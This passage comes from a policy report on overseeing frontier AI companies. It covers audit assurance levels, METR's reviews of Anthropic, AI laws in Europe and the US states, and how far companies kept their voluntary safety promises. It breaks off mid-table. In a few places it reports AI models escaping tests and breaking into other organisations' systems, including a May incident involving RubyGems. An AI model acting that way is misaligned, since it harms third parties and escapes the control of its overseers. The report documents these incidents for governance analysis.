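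At the end of the audit, the company can correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives receive the full report, and in some cases a regulator may too. The public gets a summary or redacted version.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Not every audit can do all of this, and readers need to know how reliable each one is. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels grade the audit rather than the company, so a scathing report at a high level would be more reliable than a glowing one at a low level.

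**AAL-1** matches the best outside assessments being done when the paper came out. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly assess the properties of a particular system. At Larkfield, the auditor might get several weeks with Larkfield 3 and a description of its safeguards. The auditor could then report how the model behaved in the tests, but would largely have to trust Larkfield that customers get the same version. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

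At **AAL-2**, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the whole organisation. Larkfield's auditor might read the minutes of the meeting that approved the release, interview the engineers who disagreed and sample the logs. The auditor's conclusion could then cover how Larkfield manages risk, although a company that tried to deceive its auditor might still succeed. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

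**AAL-3** and **AAL-4** require the auditor to cover all relevant systems, processes and risks while taking progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Larkfield's auditor would have to know that no secret copy of the model existed and that nobody had edited the logs before handing them over. According to the paper, neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and the paper recommends research and early trials to get there.

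The White House Accord doesn't mention these levels or any others. Asking each signatory to state the level of its audit would be an easy improvement, since outsiders could then see at once if one company had bought a much weaker audit than another.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Two reviews that METR published in the autumn of 2026 come closest to showing what such an audit can achieve at a frontier company. In the first, released on October 20, METR examined the section of Anthropic's risk report in which the company argued that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low.

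METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. If so, the conclusion might no longer hold when Anthropic builds a more capable model. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

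Private examples left out of the public version affected this judgement, leading METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published material would have formed too favourable a view, which is the problem that Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to solve.

The second review, on November 5, covered how fast Anthropic's AI research was speeding up. Using the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers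 move faster.

That reason is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot from knowing which methods worked. But the public can't see the evidence and has to trust METR's reading of it. Financial audits work similarly, but investors have had decades to learn how far to trust auditors.

I would call METR's October review a strong AAL-1 review with some of the depth of AAL-2 but not its breadth, though this rating is mine, not METR's. The review went beyond a typical AAL-1 assessment in two ways that belong to AAL-2. METR used non-public material to challenge what Anthropic had written, and it judged Anthropic's reasoning and monitoring as well as a model's test scores. But the review covered only one section of one report and one of the paper's four kinds of risk. It did not cover Anthropic's information security or the harm people might do with its models. The November review had similarly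 deep access on an even narrower question. Neither comes near AAL-3, since METR still depended on Anthropic to provide the right records.

### Who would do the auditing

The Frontier Model Forum concedes that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Desai divides potential assessors into technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers work, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and records. An audit needs both kinds of expertise, and neither alone qualifies someone to judge a whole AI company. Brundage and colleagues suggest that firms with different skills form consortia or subcontract parts of the work.

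The American Institute of CPAs and a company called AIUC recently announced a joint service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's security controls, with technical tests of AI agents. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter. Desai considers the service promising but adds that good methods don't guarantee good assessors.

Singapore has tried to create a market for such work. In February 2025, its AI Verify Foundation and its technology and media regulator began a Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers learned that the important risks depended heavily on the setting, and that ready-made test data rarely suited the task. They also often had to examine the steps inside an application because its final answer didn't reveal enough, which supports the case for deep access. But the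 pilot covered only applications built on AI models, such as chatbots and document summarisers, so it didn't train people to check the companies that make the underlying models.

The UK government started by trying to develop the auditing profession. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills AI assurers need and work out what information companies should share. This work could later lead to professional certification. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. It had counted 524 firms in the British AI assurance market in 2024, but most of their potential clients are ordinary businesses that use AI, and very few of the firms would have the staff or the security to audit OpenAI.

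Cost is another difficulty. Desai warned that smaller developers will go without assurance if it becomes too expensive, and argued that the requirements should match the risk. For the six signatories, even a very thorough audit would cost little compared with training models, and the main constraint is a shortage of people who can do the work.

Because of that scarcity, some people question the need for a private auditing profession. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on a policy framework that a frontier developer had proposed, observed that there are only about five frontier labs. With so few companies to examine, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. I find the argument about speed persuasive, since AISI already has skilled staff and secure ways of handling models,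 but I find the argument about independence less convincing. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, and a government that hopes to win an AI race has its own reasons to prefer a favourable report.

The institute also proposed holding developers legally liable for severe harms, so that ignoring their assessors would have consequences. Companies that had gone through an assessment would get no blanket exemption. The developer's framework had included liability only as a single principle, and the White House Accord leaves liability out.

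## The case for binding law

A company that breaks the White House Accord risks little more than embarrassment. Supporters of binding law see this as the basic flaw in every voluntary scheme. They want duties that companies can't drop when compliance becomes expensive, and officials who can punish companies that try. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws, though their requirements differ greatly. The European law has by far the heaviest fines, and it may soon be tested for the first time against OpenAI and Anthropic.

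### The complaint against promises

The simplest complaint is that companies may stop cooperating with AISI at any time, as Rost (2026) pointed out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. If a company withholds a model from AISI before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. AISI itself could also disappear, since no legislation established it. Citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Rost adds that nothing would replace AISI if it lost political support.

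A company can also comply with a voluntary commitment by changing it. Rost cites Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safety framework, which outside observers said weakened several commitments. The Seoul commitments allow such changes if the company explains them publicly.

Competition makes both problems worse. Rost argues that rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, so when one company lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in September calling for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. A company that paused alone would probably lose customers to its rivals, so even executives who want to slow down have a reason to wait for a rule that binds everyone.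 A national law solves this problem only among companies under its jurisdiction.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, takes a similar view. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that he was preparing to warn in October that the companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The measures it described were much milder. Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, would have to report more AI-related security breaches. Under that amendment, OpenAI could still refuse to give AISI access to a model. A proposed Frontier AI Bill would have made evaluations mandatory, but Rost noted that Parliament had not passed it by early 2026.

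The last complaint is that nobody has clear authority to stop a release. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and several other non-profits therefore sued in San Francisco on November 12, 2026. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want a judge to block five companies from developing more advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' own executives that AI could threaten humanity. If they won, a judge would have to use laws written for other purposes to decide how much AI development is too dangerous.

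In June the American government used an export law to stop one model, Anthropic's Fable, but the law doesn't specify in advance which models a company may release or what it would have to fix to put a model back on sale. Supporters of regulation can reasonably argue that the alternative to written rules is often improvised ones.

### Rating company promises against other kinds of oversight

Rost's paper, published in April 2026, also compares voluntary commitments with other arrangements. It takes six conditions for legitimate authority from political theory and turns each into a question:

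- **Legitimacy:** does the arrangement justify its decisions publicly, in terms that the people bound by them could accept?
- **Accountability:** can an independent body see what the overseen party does, make it explain itself and impose consequences?
- **Corrigibility:** can an outsider correct, restrict or halt the AI system?
- **Non-domination:** can the people affected challenge decisions?
- **Subsidiarity:** do decisions happen at the lowest level that can handle them?
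- **Institutional resilience:** does oversight keep working when part of it fails?

Rost asked these questions about six arrangements and rated each of the 36 answers strong, adequate, strained or failing. The table shows four of the arrangements. The other two were the software that American courts use in sentencing and the international inspection of nuclear material, which Rost included as an analogy.

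| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |
| AISI | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |

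The company commitments in the first row include the Seoul commitments, earlier promises made to the White House in July 2023, and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They fail on four dimensions and are strained on the other two, the worst result in the sample. AISI fails only on corrigibility, because it cannot require a company to change or withhold a model. American medical regulation does best, because the Food and Drug Administration can examine a device before sale and recall it afterwards.

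These ratings are one person's judgement. Rost published the criteria and evidence so that others could repeat the exercise, but no second rater had done so, and Rost presents the patterns as hypotheses. Rost acknowledges that a reviewer could reasonably lower the commitments' rating for corrigibility to failing. Another reviewer might say that subsidiarity doesn't apply to private promises, because it concerns levels of government.

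Some of the failing grades also follow almost automatically from the criteria. An arrangement that exercises something like government authority without democratic authorisation fails on legitimacy. Private promises never have that authorisation, so the companies would have received the same grade on legitimacy however well they had behaved.

The accountability scores have a different problem because they rest on evidence about different parties. The evidence for AISI is mostly about the institute's own openness and its answers to Parliament, while the evidence for the commitments is about the companies. This may explain why AISI, which can't punish anybody, scores higher than the EU AI Act, under which regulators can impose fines. The Act's score on corrigibility looks too high, because the criteria for "adequate" include evidence that the power to correct has been used, and the Commission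 could not yet enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

Rost also warns that the most capable AI systems have the weakest oversight, so six cases can't show whether the technology or the institutions cause the problems. The medical regulator has a century of experience and reviews much simpler products. Its good ratings are encouraging for supporters of binding law, but they don't show that a new regulator could do as well with frontier models.

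### What the laws require

The EU AI Act imposes the widest duties. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to do large-scale harm. A company that makes such a model must test it with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

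These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation and require a company to reduce risks. Under *Article 93*, it may also request that a company restrict a model's availability in Europe, withdraw it or recall it.

A company that refuses a request can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if a company withholds access to a model or gives incomplete or misleading information. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's side. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act does not require a company to obtain a licence before releasing a general-purpose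 model, so disputes would often concern a product already on sale.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, concentrates on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

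| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models, report incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |

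Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, earns €10 billion a year and hides a serious incident. Europe could fine it up to €300 million. California could fine it $1 million, about an hour of Larkfield's revenue. The state laws therefore depend heavily on publicity and on companies' reluctance to be seen breaking the law. They also let companies loosen their own thresholds, which critics complain about in the Seoul commitments. Under the Californian law, Larkfield could do this if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

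The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new measures on outside audits in Illinois, California and Virginia. Only the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, requires frontier developers to be audited. They must hire an independent auditor every year, and the law sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. The law is considerably stronger than the White House Accord, which doesn't require companies to publish any of an auditor's findings.

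California's two measures concern AI auditors. Senate Bill 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards for auditors, and Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register and bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits. A developer that never hires an auditor violates neither measure. Virginia's House Bill 797 only orders a legislative commission to study licensing, so it places no requirements on developers yet.

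### Europe's first cases

The Commission began by sending questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called this a necessary first step but, in effect, warned the Commission's supporters not to mistake it for enforcement.

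The AI Office soon looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic because their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the inquiry in October. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

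On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) said these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisation. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so an investigation is likely but not certain.

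An earlier case shows how little a legal duty can achieve without enforcement. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The AI Act's reporting duty had been in force for nine months by then, but the Commission could not impose fines for almost three more months. Soares reported that Brussels had acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the required report.

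### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. It also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. According to a recital to the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the law should respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act on the summer's incidents, because both happened during tests.

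Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is essentially product law. It uses concepts such as "placing on the market", which suit consumer products such as toasters better than an AI agent that does damage before it goes on sale. Gori added that experts have not yet agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model before its release.

The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The testing exemption also does not cover tests in real-world conditions, as the text reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX shows. An agent that breaks into a real company has plainly acted in the real world, but its developer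 may have planned only a simulation.

Matteo Pistillo of the testing organisation Apollo Research argued in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that a company can put a model into service without selling anything, by giving the model to its own staff. Pistillo would still exempt the tests beforehand and models used only for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warned companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. OpenAI had reported that an internal research model played the largest confirmed part in one break-in.

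The differences would matter if Larkfield 4 escaped from a simulated network and damaged a real hospital in Lyon. If Larkfield later sold the model in Europe, the Commission could argue that the company should have managed the model's risks from the start. If Larkfield never sold it but let engineers in its Paris office use it every day, the Commission would need an argument like Pistillo's. Larkfield would have its best defence if nobody had ever used the model outside tests.

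That would be unfortunate, since companies know least about a model when they first test it, and it often has the fewest safeguards then. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids part of the problem by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from models they use internally. European legislators could do the same, but until they do, the argument about the exemption will probably continue in court.

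### Objections to legislating

**Law lags behind the technology.** The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Several generations of models came out in between. The text has stayed more current than one might expect, because Article 55 requires state-of-the-art testing without naming a test and leaves the details to codes of practice and technical standards. Those can change without a new law, though Rost notes that the European bodies writing standards for the Act have repeatedly been late.

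Staffing is a more serious constraint. The Next Web reported that the AI Office unit that evaluates the most advanced models employs 36 people. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. In May, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks. One of them, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, says the Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing, money and expertise to use them quickly.

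Even a well-staffed regulator might act too late. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut down the model and moved to another, which makes a recall order worthless. Pandit would instead have regulators look ahead, for instance by restricting a company's models from using the internet until the company has solved a safety problem.

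Legislators who try to get ahead of the technology can ban too much. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in an article titled *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. Defining what to ban is harder than requiring a company to test a model and report the results.

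**Companies will be less candid.** AISI and its partners say that companies share more when they do so willingly. AISI assessed Anthropic's Mythos promptly, while the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to it. This doesn't clearly support the claim, because it happened before August, so the Office was also relying on voluntary access. Anthropic may have hesitated to show its model to a future regulator, or may have trusted AISI more.

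The October requests are better evidence, and they support the case for the law. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered less than the AI Office wanted, and both replied once it made a formal demand. The Commission has not said how good the replies were. The risk of a fine for a misleading answer gives a company a strong reason to be accurate, but also a reason to have its lawyers write the whole reply. A regulator may therefore learn more about the subjects it asks about, but less about those it didn't think to raise.

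The objection that small developers will bear the cost of binding law is stronger against some laws than others. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers only models with systemic risk, so neither would apply to a start-up that builds a scheduling assistant.

A small company with an unusually capable model could have more trouble in Europe. The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a firm with €50 million in turnover, that is 30% of a year's revenue, ten times the share a large company risks. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to fine a small firm that much, but investors might still worry.

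### Promises that have become law

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that promises can prepare the ground for legislation, and events have largely confirmed this. At Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and follow them. California has since required large developers to do both, and it can fine those that break their own frameworks. The Illinois law also requires developers to publish a framework and update it every year.

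The strongest Seoul promise, to hold back a model whose risks the company can't reduce enough, is now partly reflected in European law. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories commit to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties, unless it follows a European standard. The Commission also considers commitments in the code when it sets a fine, and it can make new commitments binding if a company offers them during talks about a risky model.

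Legal backing for the Bletchley promise to let governments test models has been more uneven. Pisonero Hernández reported that, in Europe, Virkkunen said access would become mandatory, where necessary, once the AI Office's full powers began. Companies still decide for themselves whether to grant access in Britain, whose government obtained the promise, and under American federal law.

Legislators found it easier to adopt rules that the leading companies had already accepted, and the companies had less reason to fight them. But the new laws kept the main weakness of the voluntary promises. California can fine Larkfield for crossing a threshold that Larkfield still sets itself.

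## Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Supporters of binding law expect companies to drop a voluntary promise once it becomes expensive. Several groups have tested this by comparing what companies promised in 2023 and 2024 with what they have published since. Most leading companies published the documents they had promised. They have been much less reliable about promises that might stop them from releasing a product, and at least five have loosened their safety frameworks.

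### The promises of 2023

The longest record comes from a set of promises older than the Seoul commitments. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, including Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers, from help with weapons to bias;
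2. share information about risks with governments and each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by employees;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, including the results of safety tests;
7. study risks to society, protect privacy and protect children;
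8. use AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and help the public understand the technology.

The list of good practices at the start of the Seoul commitments repeats most of the 2023 White House promises. The companies meant to keep the 2023 promises until laws on the same subjects came into force, but the White House created no way to check whether they did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked 16 companies against the eight commitments, which they turned into 30 yes-or-no questions. For the promise to protect model weights, for example, they asked whether the company stores the weights securely, has a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits access to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately answered every question for each company, using only what the companies had published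 by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), and Apple came last with 13%. No company met all 30 conditions. Scores also varied greatly between promises.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
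| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Attacking their own models | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still better than the companies did on any other promise.

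The paper gives two average scores for protecting model weights. They differ only because the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while the detailed table gives it full marks. By either average, this promise had the least public evidence behind it.

### When silence counts as failure

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing evidence and still score badly. A company that secures its model weights but says nothing about it would get the same zero as one that leaves them on an unprotected server.

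Companies have a good reason to say little about their security, since a detailed description of it would help attackers. But at least one company published enough to pass each of the three security questions, so complete silence isn't necessary.

Companies have much less excuse for staying silent about rewards for reporting flaws, because a reward works only if people know about it. According to the paper's text, half the companies scored zero on this promise. Those zeros are probably better evidence of a broken promise than the lower score on security.

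Wang and colleagues were also sometimes generous, giving credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose this standard because the promise to work on "protecting children" doesn't specify what a company has to do.

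Some differences between companies are too large for the method to explain. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The later group had two months less to comply, which is too little to explain the gap. The researchers suspect that the first signatories were already working in ways that fit the promises.

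### Who published a safety framework

The 20 Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. In mid-March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed what they had done.

| Published by mid-March 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
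| A related document (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM had summarised how it already governed AI, but the summary did not include a framework for severe risks. Samsung's document covered AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the 16 original signatories had a framework, though xAI's was only a draft. This count excludes Magic and Nvidia, which joined the commitments later.

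The Midas Project (2025) tracked the same promise but applied a stricter standard. On February 19 it announced that most of the 16 companies had not delivered everything they promised, and it named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral. The two counts are compatible because a company can publish a framework that leaves out some of the required contents.

The Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds and, in the extreme case, to halt both development and release. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline for publishing these commitments, METR reviewed the same 12 frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By that test, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published what they promised.

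The total has probably changed little since then. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a framework, so a company may have one that the public can't read.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 documents for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company finds risks, how it analyses them and sets limits, how it reduces them, and who is in charge. Within each group, more important criteria carry more weight. Each document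 could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion, and firm language scored higher than "we may consider".

One criterion is whether the company states, at least in words, how much risk it will accept in each area of danger. Meta got 75% because it listed the catastrophes it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but set no limit for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

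Meta's good mark raised its final score only slightly. It got 10% on a related criterion, for setting a limit that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and almost every company got zero for explaining how it had chosen its limits. Meta therefore scored 22% for setting limits on risk, which was still the best result of the 12 companies. Its score for risk analysis as a whole was 27%, because it got weak marks for measurable warning signs and safeguards. It scored 23% for finding risks, 20% for reducing them and 15% for governance, and the average of the four scores is 21%.

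That put Meta fourth, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and G42 (24%). Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. G42's third place warrants some caution because SaferAI had helped it write its framework.

The median score of 18% is low, but Stelling and colleagues describe their standard as aspirational, and aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. It is fairer to compare each company with what AI companies have already managed. A framework that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore do much better without inventing anything, particularly on governance, where the best existing answers together score 75%.

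The grades measure how strong the companies' promises are, not whether the companies keep them. A weak promise is easy to keep. Eight of the 12 companies scored 25% or less on having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short, and none scored more than 50%. If a framework says only that managers may consider a pause, a brief discussion is enough to comply. A company can also score well for a promise it then ignores. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which companies usually report them.

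### Frameworks that became weaker

xAI finished its framework in August 2025, and several promises in the February draft had become optional. The draft had committed the company to letting outside experts attack its safeguards. The final version said that xAI "may" give outside experts fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that it might notify them.

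The draft also included specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4, released a month before the final version, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI hadn't formally adopted the draft, so it broke no rule, but anyone who read the draft in February as a guide to what xAI would do was misled.

Google DeepMind's changes were more mixed. Its second framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research, compared with 2020 to 2024, as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Its third replaced the number with a reference to "historical rates". The third framework also allowed the company to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. However, it covered more dangers, including models that manipulate people and models that pursue goals of their own.

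In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. This was a bigger retreat than xAI's or Google DeepMind's, but Anthropic published a long explanation, as the Seoul commitments require. On this point it complied better than the other two companies, which did not clearly justify their changes. Anthropic revises its policy often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

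By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. That means at least five of the 12 companies have loosened their frameworks, including most of the leading American developers.

Some of the companies gave competition as their reason. The disadvantage of pausing alone is a serious argument, but it applied equally in May 2024, when the companies signed at Seoul. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, so a company that will pause only if others do has moved away from what it signed, even if it can argue that its own threshold has changed.

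### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models by "meaningful margins", without publishing a model card. Within days it had offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch on April 3 that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for its full launch. Fortune (2025) then reported that critics thought Google had violated both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments. Google did not answer the magazine's questions about whether AISI had tested the model.

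The model card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release, and had only a brief section on safety. A 17-page version followed on April 28. According to TIME, it reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It mentioned outside testers but didn't name them.

On August 29, in an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025), 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who compared the release to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes failed.

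According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the letter demanded that Google treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it and publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. It also demanded that Google name the government bodies and other outsiders that tested each release, and say when they did so.

Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by AISI. It also named the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first time, telling TIME that they were AISI and outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But AISI had received the model only after its release.

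PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* makes two charges. The first is that Google violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment, because it published nothing about safety for three weeks. The word "spirit" is fair, since Google says it tested the model beforehand and the Seoul text sets no date for publishing the results. The text doesn't define deployment either, but calling a release experimental is a poor excuse when hundreds of millions of people can use the model.

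The campaigners' second charge, the stronger part of their complaint, is that Google explicitly broke its promise to explain how outsiders, such as governments, help assess its models. Google might reply that the promise calls for a general explanation, not a list of testers for every model. But a company that has promised to explain the role of governments should be able to say whether a government institute tested its best model, and Google took five months to do so.

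OpenAI and xAI also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and the tool's safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI had better ones. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so OpenAI had a reasonable case. xAI had published no report on Grok 4 when the letter came out. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

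### The grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute published the most recent scorecard in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3. The institute averaged their grades on the American A-to-F scale. Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Overall grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
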